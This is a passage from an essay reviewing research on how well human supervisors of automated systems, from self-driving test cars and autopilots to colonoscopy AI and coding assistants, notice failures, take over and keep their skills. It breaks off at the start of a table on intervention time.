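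Green is right that investigators who call a lapse inevitable should closely examine whoever relied on it not happening. But it was not inevitable that this operator would watch a television show, which Uber's rules and Arizona law both prohibited. The decline in attention that Mackworth measured happens to people who are trying to stay alert, and the operator does not seem to have been trying. Even so, Uber had created a job that many people would eventually do badly.

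Much of the NTSB's evidence concerns Uber. The company had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the videos. The operator had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her overall performance a few months earlier. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. That person used to take notes on the system while the driver watched the road, and could have spotted a hazard or objected to the phone. The remaining operator had to do both jobs, which sometimes meant looking away from the road to use a tablet.

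Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its braking system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The real system might have done somewhat worse, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but it would not have depended on anyone's attention.

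When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's braking on and put two people in each car. It also installed cameras that sounded an alert if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB considered these changes a first step. Such cameras can detect where an operator is looking, but an operator can look at the road while thinking about something else.

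## Does watching a machine prepare a person to take over?

A supervisor who watches the machine closely throughout may still step in later or less well than someone who was controlling it all along. Researchers have studied this "out-of-the-loop performance problem" since the 1970s. Typically, they have some people run a machine while others watch it, make something go wrong, and compare how well the two groups notice and respond.

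### Steering and watching

In one of the best-known of these experiments, 18 people either steered a cursor on a screen or watched an autopilot steer it. *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) reports that those who steered noticed changes in the cursor's behaviour faster and more accurately than those who watched.

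*The Internal Model* (Kessel and Wickens, 1978) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The task was to keep a cursor on a target that wandered around the screen. At first, the control stick mainly set the cursor's speed. From time to time, the experimenters changed this so that the stick mainly set the cursor's acceleration. The cursor then kept moving after the stick had returned to the centre, so whoever was steering had to start braking early. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they hadn't noticed it within about six seconds, the cursor went back to normal.

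The experiment lasted six days, and some participants changed roles halfway through. Those who steered for three days and then watched were better at noticing changes than people who were new to watching. Three days of watching did very little for either job. People who continued to watch did no better than beginners had, and those who switched to steering had a small head start that disappeared by their second day of steering.

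Kessel and Wickens attribute this to the feedback people get from acting. Someone pushing a shopping trolley knows at once that a wheel has jammed, because the trolley resists and a push no longer has its usual effect. They can also give it a small shove to check. Someone walking behind may see only that the trolley is veering slightly to the left, or may see nothing wrong if the person pushing it corrects for the wheel.

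Resistance from the stick seems to matter less than Kessel and Wickens expected. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, describes a second experiment they ran, in which the stick either resisted the hand or moved freely. People with the free-moving stick detected the changes just as well. They could still feel where their hand was, so the experiment doesn't rule out every kind of bodily feedback. But it makes it more plausible that steering helps partly because people know what they have just told the machine to do and can compare this with what it does, whereas a watcher would have to guess the autopilot's commands.

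Watching has advantages too, since it leaves a person free to look for problems. In a 1977 experiment that Gawron describes, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility and, on some approaches, in gusting wind. The pilots took longer to detect failures in the part of the steering they controlled than in the part the autopilot controlled. They also missed some failures in their own part but none in the autopilot's, the opposite of what Kessel and Wickens found.

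The engineer William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both results could be right, because controlling a machine helps a person detect failures only if the controls give useful clues and the work is light enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, it just adds work. Following a target with a cursor leaves attention to spare, but landing blind in a gusty wind probably does not. This explanation seems plausible, though Rouse proposed it after seeing the results, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

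Whether a person notices a failure also depends on how it shows itself. In a 1968 simulator study in the same review, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped responding, compared with 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered the aircraft off course. Some of the pilots who noticed a problem misidentified which part of the autopilot had failed, and others switched off the wrong part or the whole autopilot. So even people trained to fly the aircraft could know that they should intervene without knowing which intervention was right.

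### When the aid stops working

A person who takes over has to both notice the failure and do the job. Endsley and Kiris studied this in 1995 with a navigation task, in which an expert system (software that applies rules taken from human experts) helped people make decisions. Participants' control ranged from making the decisions alone to leaving them to the system. When the system failed, everyone had to make the decisions without it.

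Participants who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Participants who kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who only receive a decision think about it less thoroughly than people who have to make it.

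A driver who follows a satnav across an unfamiliar city looks at every junction, but may not know which way is north if the satnav's battery dies. A passenger who had been planning the route with a paper map would know, because they had already needed to work it out several times.

Gawron describes a similar result from an experiment in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults in a simulated ship with one of two aids. One aid diagnosed the fault by itself. The other made students enter the relevant readings first, so they had to look at the evidence for its advice. Both aids gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic one took more wrong actions. After the experimenters removed the aids, the students who had entered the readings approached problems in a more structured way.

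These results raise the question of which part of a job a person should keep. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and shared these parts between person and computer in different ways. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the student or the computer had to choose which to target. The ten arrangements ranged from fully manual to fully automatic. In some ten-minute trials the automation failed three times, and the student had to do everything by hand for a minute.

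Handing over the last part, carrying out the choice, improved performance most while the automation worked, but it was also what made recovery worse when the automation failed. When the computer only selected the option, people had a lower workload and were more aware of the situation, but person and computer together performed only slightly better. Performance was worse when people and computers generated options together than when either did it alone.

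The awareness result doesn't fit the satnav explanation well, because people who no longer had to choose should have become less aware. They may have used the effort they saved to look around. The order of the four parts may not carry over to real supervision, since clicking on boxes is a very simple action and a real supervisor would rarely meet three failures in ten minutes.

Some evidence suggests that keeping a small part of a job helps professionals too. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 experienced pilots steer a simulated aircraft, respond to warning lights and gauges, and deal with targets on the ground. In one condition, the computer found each target, chose the weapon and fired it. In another, the pilot stayed in the loop by confirming the computer's choices and firing. Pilots responded faster to the lights and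 gauges when they kept the job of firing, even though it gave them more to do. This fits Hancock's earlier suspicion that being responsible for an action without controlling it is itself a burden, but the experiment did not test how well the pilots could take over targeting after a failure.

### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Drivers who must take over from a self-steering car already know how to steer and brake, so they ought to avoid an obstacle they are looking at. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested this on a track in Sweden with Volvo Cars employees.

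For 30 minutes, the test car steered itself and followed another car at speeds of up to 70 km/h. It drove almost perfectly, but the drivers had to supervise it. Then the car in front swerved, revealing an obstacle in the lane about three seconds ahead. The obstacle was either a full rubbish bag or an inflatable dummy car. Drivers could have glimpsed it from a bend several seconds earlier. For 76 of the drivers, the test car did not brake, and 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

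The researchers had tried to prevent this. They gave 16 drivers a written manual that explained the car's limitations. The other 60 took a half-hour class up to two weeks before the test, where they learned that the car could not detect objects on the road and watched videos about when to intervene. All 76 received warnings if they looked away for too long, and 30 also received them if they let go of the wheel.

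| Preparation | Hit the rubbish bag | Hit the dummy car |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, and reminders to look at the road | 5 of 16 | Not tested |
| Class, and reminders to look at the road | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Class, and reminders to look at the road and hold the wheel | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. But the differences in crashes were small enough to be due to chance, and seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel had their hands on it shortly before the collision. Experiencing an earlier failure didn't prevent crashes either. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane with each of the 16 drivers who had read the manual, and six of them let it. Five of the 16 hit the bag fifteen minutes later.

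Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but wrongly expected the car to deal with it. One of them explained, "I thought that the car would brake or stop." The researchers compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other. Unlike someone driving by hand, a supervisor has to judge whether the machine will act, and by the time it is clear that it won't, there may be no time left to intervene.

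Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers. Those who crashed were generally later at every step, including showing surprise, taking hold of the wheel and steering. Some never touched the wheel. About 95 per cent of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and every driver who crashed reported high trust in it. However, drivers rated their trust after the event, and a driver who has just hit a dummy car without braking has an obvious reason to say they trusted the automation.

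These drivers also may not have been fully attentive. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little earlier in the drive. They were looking at the obstacle at the end, but they may have thought less about the road and their own part in the driving during the preceding half hour. The experiment therefore shows clearly that looking at a danger is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about someone who has watched carefully throughout.

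The crash rate is probably a poor guide to ordinary roads. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, a safety driver was with them, and a rubbish bag does not look very dangerous. Two of the five drivers in the first group who hit the bag said they had chosen not to intervene. The experiment also had no comparison group driving the same route by hand. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared driving by hand with supervising a car that steers and controls its own speed. When supervising, drivers began to respond to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, than when driving by hand. Most of them acted in anticipation of hazards when driving by hand, but they were less inclined to do so when supervising.

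In the Volvo experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle. Most people could still take over after watching an almost perfect machine for half an hour, but watching it left a minority waiting for the machine to act. Neither the class nor the reminders identified these drivers or corrected their behavior.

### The higher the tree

If a little automation leaves people slightly worse at taking over, more automation might leave them much worse. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, they expect performance to improve while the automation works and to suffer more when it fails.

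In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They used 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of these reported how large their effects were, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and from worst to best performance, giving conditions the same rank if they did not differ significantly. They then measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it gets worse with every step, and 0 if there is no overall tendency.

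| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern. Both averages for performance were statistically significant. The average for awareness was only just significant, and the one for workload narrowly missed significance. Results varied a great deal between experiments. Of the 11 that measured awareness, automation had no effect on it in four, and awareness went up in two.

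These numbers measure how consistent the effect is, but not how large. An experiment in which crews with highly automated systems took one second longer to recover would count as much as one in which they took a minute longer, provided both differences were statistically significant. An employer can conclude from the table that people will tend to recover less well when a more automated system fails, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

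Onnasch and her colleagues also looked for a point at which the harm from automation rises sharply. They think it lies between automation that analyses information, such as software that names a patient's likely illness, and automation that chooses what to do, such as software that picks the treatment. In the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of this line, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. People remember things better when they have produced them themselves, so it makes sense that choosing an action would keep them prepared.

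The −0.90 is much less solid than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a breakdown. Endsley and Kaber's results also differ slightly. In their experiment, giving up carrying out actions hurt recovery, while awareness was better when the computer chose the actions. Either way, people who may have to take over should keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out. Onnasch and her colleagues found no middle level below which automation brings benefits without drawbacks.

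### Nuclear crews who did not fit the pattern

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Three experiments tested experts, which is too few to show whether expertise makes a difference, although Onnasch and her colleagues saw no sign that it did.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed operating crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with failures, nor did it reduce their workload. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying findings from simple tasks to complex work.

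Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. That effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. In the experiment, the automation was an assistant that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The failure was a plant valve that did not close, and the assistant kept working normally.

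The objection is strong. More automation can easily help a driver whose satnav is working when a road turns out to be closed, and hurt a driver whose satnav directs them onto a railway line. But supervisors face both kinds of problem, and Jamieson and Skraaning's finding is useful for the first. If a nozzle on the farmer's sprayer blocks and the software reports this correctly, there is little reason to expect that a more automated report would slow the farmer's response.

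Wickens and colleagues also object to how the experiment measured awareness. It asked operators how important various readings were in a given state of the plant. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and general training in how plants work would be enough to answer many such questions. This makes it hard to conclude that automation made the crews more aware of the plant's current state. But the objection doesn't explain why their answers improved with automation, since their general training was the same throughout. The higher degrees of automation may have drawn their attention to the readings that mattered.

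The experiment had eight crews in each condition, so it might have missed a real decline in how well crews handled failures. Because it did not measure routine performance, it also could not show a trade-off between routine performance and failure handling. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, which Wickens and colleagues count in favour of the lumberjack effect. Those reports are relevant evidence, but professional operators have often heard that automation makes people lose touch with the plant, and the crews may have reported what they expected to feel.

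Another nuclear experiment fits the lumberjack pattern better. Tao (2021) studied computerised emergency procedures and found that a high level of automation gave good performance and a lower workload, but reduced operators' situation awareness. Two experiments on different procedures can't settle how far the effect applies to complex work, and Wickens and colleagues say the question remains open. Skraaning and Jamieson have since continued the debate, using airline accidents to argue that researchers need a better account of what an "automation failure" is.

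### From students to operators

Jamieson and Skraaning argue more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. In a reply to Kaber, they describe complex systems as essentially unpredictable and doubt that anyone can deduce how people will perform in them from experiments on simple tasks. They would prefer to build principles from studies of the complex settings themselves. This is a fair reason not to apply a figure from students clicking on boxes to a control room. But if complex systems are that unpredictable, a result from one nuclear simulator is also an unreliable guide to aircraft, ships or even other nuclear plants.

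Licensed operators may do better than students because they have long training in how the plant behaves, while a student usually learns the task and the automation on the same day, with no earlier experience to draw on. Kessel and Wickens found that people who had controlled a system were better at watching it afterwards, so operators who have run a plant by hand may lose less by watching than students who never have. Nuclear operators also work in crews, and one member may notice what another has missed.

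Yet a person can be expert at a job without being expert at supervising a machine that does it. The drivers in the Volvo experiment had held a licence for about 25 years on average and knew how to avoid a rubbish bag, but they had only just started to supervise a car that drove itself. The studies of complacency showed that private pilots and air traffic controllers can also miss more when they rely on automation.

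Researchers could narrow the gap by giving novices and experienced operators the same task. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did something like this in its work on control rooms, running three large experiments with novices and then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. To settle the lumberjack dispute, such an experiment would need an assistant that sometimes fails without warning, several degrees of automation, and measures of performance before and after the failure.

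Until someone runs that study, the student experiments may be a better guide to some supervisors than to others. A newly hired contractor who supervises sprayers from an office and has never driven one has more in common with the students than a nuclear crew does, since the crew has years of training and knows its plant well.

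## What happens to the skills a supervisor would need?

The experiments on taking over from a machine lasted minutes, or at most a few days, but a supervisor may watch the same machine for ten years. By the end, they may be much less able to do the machine's job themselves.

Suppose the sprayer starts to slide down a wet bank and someone has to drive it by hand. The farmer drove sprayers for twenty years but hasn't touched the controls since buying the automated model, so the skill has faded. The contractor in the office has never driven one and never learned the skill. A farm manager once learned on a course which switch locks the differential, but won't remember it until that evening, too late to help.

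Bainbridge explains how each of these failures happens. Manual skill lies largely in knowing how far to move a control and when. Experienced process operators can bring a plant's output to a new level smoothly with few adjustments. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct and overshoot the other way, like someone in an unfamiliar shower who turns the tap too far because the hot water takes a few seconds to arrive. At home, the same person knows where to set the tap without waiting for the water. Without practice, people lose this judgement of size and timing in particular, so a former expert who has been watching for years may control the plant like a beginner.

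Operators who are out of practice also find it hard to interpret what they see. If the output starts swinging, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own misjudged adjustment, and correcting their mistakes adds to their work. They are probably taking over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

The farm manager's problem is slow recall. How efficiently people retrieve knowledge depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. That person may remember much of it with time and a few hints, but may have neither in an emergency.

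A supervisor whose machine always does the work never gets the practice and feedback that build the skill to do it. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Suppose a plant with 20 operators automates and two of them retire each year. For the first few years, most of the people in the control room will be former manual operators, but after ten years none will be, so an employer who judged the arrangement by its early record would overrate it.

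Good displays might make the loss of skill worse. Bainbridge wonders how much operators will learn about a process from a display so clear that they hardly need to think. Some operators stay in practice on their own initiative. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

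Airline pilots are useful to study because they learned to fly by hand and now spend much of their time supervising. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' well-learned hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well. Their thinking skills, including remembering the steps of a procedure, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations, deteriorated significantly.

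Working airline pilots are in a different position, because they stay in the cockpit and are supposed to follow what the computers do. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how well these pilots retain their skills. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the steering guidance switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacons, which they had all learned in their early training.

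The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions when flying by hand and on 1 of 48 with the autopilot. The difference was not significant, though a test of 16 pilots could easily miss a moderate one. The clearest problem came when pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away, which was evidently harder when they shared control with the computer. They made speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand and left the thrust to the computer, but on only 2 of 32 when they controlled both.

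The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify where to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

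Nearly all of the pilots could still operate the equipment, but they made mistakes keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns the crew, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning shook the control column, and half of them set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who practised puzzling failures in their regular training did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar ones.

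Casner and colleagues think navigation skills may depend on whether pilots actively follow what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the flight computer navigated and 5 per cent of the time when it didn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56.

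This fits the idea that inattentive supervision erodes skill, but a simpler explanation is that pilots who daydream during a simulator session may make mistakes without having lost any skill. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group from less automated aircraft. The experiment shows that experienced supervisors can fly well by hand and still be unreliable at the thinking that flying requires, but not how much of that weakness comes from automation. As Casner and colleagues point out, the reassuring result about hand-flying also applies only to people who learned it thoroughly.

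### Recent practice or a long career?

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested the hand-flying of 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator. They approached a runway in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autopilot, steering guidance or automatic thrust. At the last moment they could not see the runway and had to climb away. Examiners rated 22 per cent of them as weak but tolerable, although none had failed the licence check they took just before. Of the pilots asked, 77 per cent felt that flying a highly automated aircraft had made their own skills worse.

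Total flying hours did not predict how well the pilots performed in the test. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held a steadier speed on the approach (the correlation between recent practice and variation in speed was −0.44). Poor speed control contributes to many accidents in which pilots handle the aircraft badly. Pilots with more hours in older, less automated aircraft made gentler control movements in parts of the test, but did not keep the aircraft closer to its intended path or speed.

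Ebbatson's conclusion that recent practice matters more than a long background in hand-flying is less well supported than it seems. With about 70 measures of performance, three or four would probably show a significant link to experience by chance. Ebbatson also appears to have used a more lenient statistical test for recent practice, since a correlation of about −0.38 has a p-value of 0.005 for recent practice but 0.010 for career experience. By the stricter test, recent practice is linked to about five measures and career experience to six. The link between recent practice and steady speed passes either test and is the best evidence in the thesis that practice in the past few weeks makes a difference.

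The pilots had also partly chosen how much to practise. Those who fly well by hand may enjoy it and do it more often, so skill may lead to practice as well as result from it. *Flying the Needles* helps a little with this problem because it compared pilots on long-haul and short-haul fleets, and a pilot's fleet probably depends less on confidence than the choice to practise does. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately by hand. Recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience did.

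### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, when the doctors used it only on some days.

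The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, as they would if those early rates had been partly luck. The overall fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but *Augmentation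 or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that time trends, a different mix of patients or the season could still explain it.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points. But in the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors in them worse at unaided examinations. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed.

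Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably hadn't lost a skill through disuse, since they had 28 years of experience on average and still did nearly half their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues think that relying on AI may have made them less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may search less actively when the software is off. That habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

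*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

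| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after first using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a decline among experienced doctors, because its margin of error is wide enough that their rate could have dropped to about 23 per cent. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. Another study they discuss, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline over three years, though doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent,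 which seems fair.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors were better at finding polyps when they used AI, but after adjustment for differences between their patients, their unaided performance was about the same afterwards as before. The study had no group of trainees who worked without AI throughout, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have learned more without it.

### Programmers who learn with an AI assistant

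People who never acquire a skill show no decline, so researchers can detect the gap only by comparing them with people who learned without the machine. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) made this comparison with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once.

AI Productivity describes a study in which one group could ask GPT-4o for help in a chat window, while the other had only web search and written documentation. Everyone had 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a 14-question quiz. According to *How AI Assistance Impacts the Formation of Coding Skills*, a summary of the study, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, so the AI group scored about a quarter less, not 17 per cent less as some reports say. The AI group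 finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance.

InfoQ (2026) reports that programmers in the AI group who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, about as well as those without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. The researchers assigned people to the AI group at random, but the people in it chose how to use the AI. Those who delegated the code may have been less interested in Trio or already struggling with it.

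Shen and Tamkin found that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. A supervisor needs all three to notice errors in an AI's code. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, likewise writes that people will still need the skills to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. But the experiment covered only one library and one short session, with the quiz straight afterwards. The AI group might have caught up on their next project, or the other group might have forgotten most of what they learned within a month.

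Other studies suggest that the way people use AI matters. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They tended to improve less when the AI's help replaced their own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams of two elite international contests. The Codeforces results are correlations, and the elite programmers may have been better at learning with or without AI.

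Better evidence may take a while. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the records of how people use AI contain millions of observations but don't measure learning, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

### People who use an aid and people who only watch

None of these studies followed people whose only job was to watch. The Polish doctors moved the camera themselves in every examination, with or without AI. The programmers had to ask the AI for what they wanted, even if it then wrote the code. Airline pilots come closest to being on the loop, but they still fly by hand for part of many flights.

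Someone who only watches gets less practice than any of them, so their manual skills probably fade at least as fast. The effect on their thinking skills is less clear. Watching gives them time to practice predicting what the machine will do next and checking whether it does. But the 747 pilots' minds wandered most when the computer had the most to do. In Kessel and Wickens' experiment, people who had never steered the cursor learned very little from three days of watching it.

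The colonoscopy studies may be relevant even to supervisors who never have to take over. Finding an adenoma without help requires the same kind of search as spotting what a machine has missed. If a few months with a good detector do make experts search less actively, they may also become worse at catching the detector's misses.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could test trained operators before and after six months in which some ran a process by hand and others only watched it. A company that is automating several identical production lines one at a time could do this at little extra cost if it chose at random which operators moved to the automated lines first.

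### How quickly does a skill come back?

Thinking skills can fade within months, and in the 1971 experiment they did so after four months without flying. Casner and colleagues see the same pattern reflected in the aviation rules. A pilot can go almost two years without flying before a flight in good visibility without passengers, but only six months before a flight on instruments, which demands more thought. Well-learned manual skills last longer, though Ebbatson's results suggest that fine speed control depends on practice in the past few weeks.

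People generally relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, as psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s. Margondai, Rader and colleagues accept this in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026), but argue that in aviation or medicine the delay while an operator relearns can be the failure. Suppose a rusty operator needs 20 minutes at the controls to regain the feel of a plant, and a novice needs 200 hours to acquire it. The operator's experience is very valuable if the automation will be out of service for a week, but if the plant will overheat in five minutes, neither of them can control it in time.

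Margondai and colleagues have not tested their theory, and there is little evidence on how long relearning takes in practice. Neither Casner and colleagues nor Ebbatson gave their pilots more practice to see how quickly they improved. An employer can be fairly confident that a former expert will recover a skill faster than a beginner will learn it, but can't tell from these studies whether recovery will take minutes or weeks.

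### Skills that nobody needs any more

People have long worried about losing skills to technology. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later generations had similar fears about printing and calculators. Most people who can no longer do long division are no worse off. If a machine does a job reliably, the time needed to stay in practice may be better spent on something else.

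Margondai and colleagues reply that AI is different because it can replace judgement itself, because companies design it to keep people using it, and because it adapts to its users. These points may apply to a chatbot that helps someone write essays or make decisions, but they have little to do with an autopilot or a crop sprayer, which people use only as long as they need to.

A skill is obsolete only if nobody relies on a person to use it when the machine fails. Nobody relies on someone whose calculator breaks to do long division, because they can borrow another calculator, but a pilot whose autopilot fails in flight has to fly the aircraft. In 2008 a computer fault pushed a cruising Airbus A330 sharply nose-down, and the crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand. Ebbatson cites this as a sign that pilots of highly automated aircraft can keep their skills and still need them.

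In another of Ebbatson's cases, the pilots of an Airbus A321 chose to land by hand at East Midlands airport in England in fairly calm weather, let the aircraft get too slow and struck the runway with its tail. Investigators found that poor manual flying skill had contributed significantly. The aircraft had no fault, so the accident might not have happened if the pilots had left the automation on. Some of the pilots Ebbatson interviewed called this a "catch 22", because flying by hand adds risk, but their skill decays if they never do it.

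An organisation can let its supervisors' manual skills lapse if it makes someone or something else the fallback. An airline could let its pilots forget how to navigate by radio beacon if each aircraft had a second, independent navigation computer and no procedure required the crew to manage without both. A farmer doesn't need to be able to drive an automated sprayer by hand if it can safely stay where it is until a mechanic arrives. The argument that a skill is obsolete fails when the organisation stops giving people practice but still relies on them in its emergency plan.

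Even a supervisor who never has to take over may need to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, and people often learn to judge work by doing it. Someone using a calculator to work out a dose of medicine doesn't need to do long division, but still has to notice when the answer is ten times too big.

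## How much time is there, and how many machines can one person supervise?

Even a supervisor who has kept all their skills needs enough time to use them. The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when intervention still helps. If the wind turns when the sprayer is 60 metres from the pond and moving towards it at three metres per second, the contractor in the distant office has 20 seconds to stop it.

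Signal delay takes up part of this time, and the contractor needs the rest to notice the problem, get oriented, decide what to do and do it. With invented but plausible figures, the 20 seconds might go like this:

| Part | What happens | Seconds |
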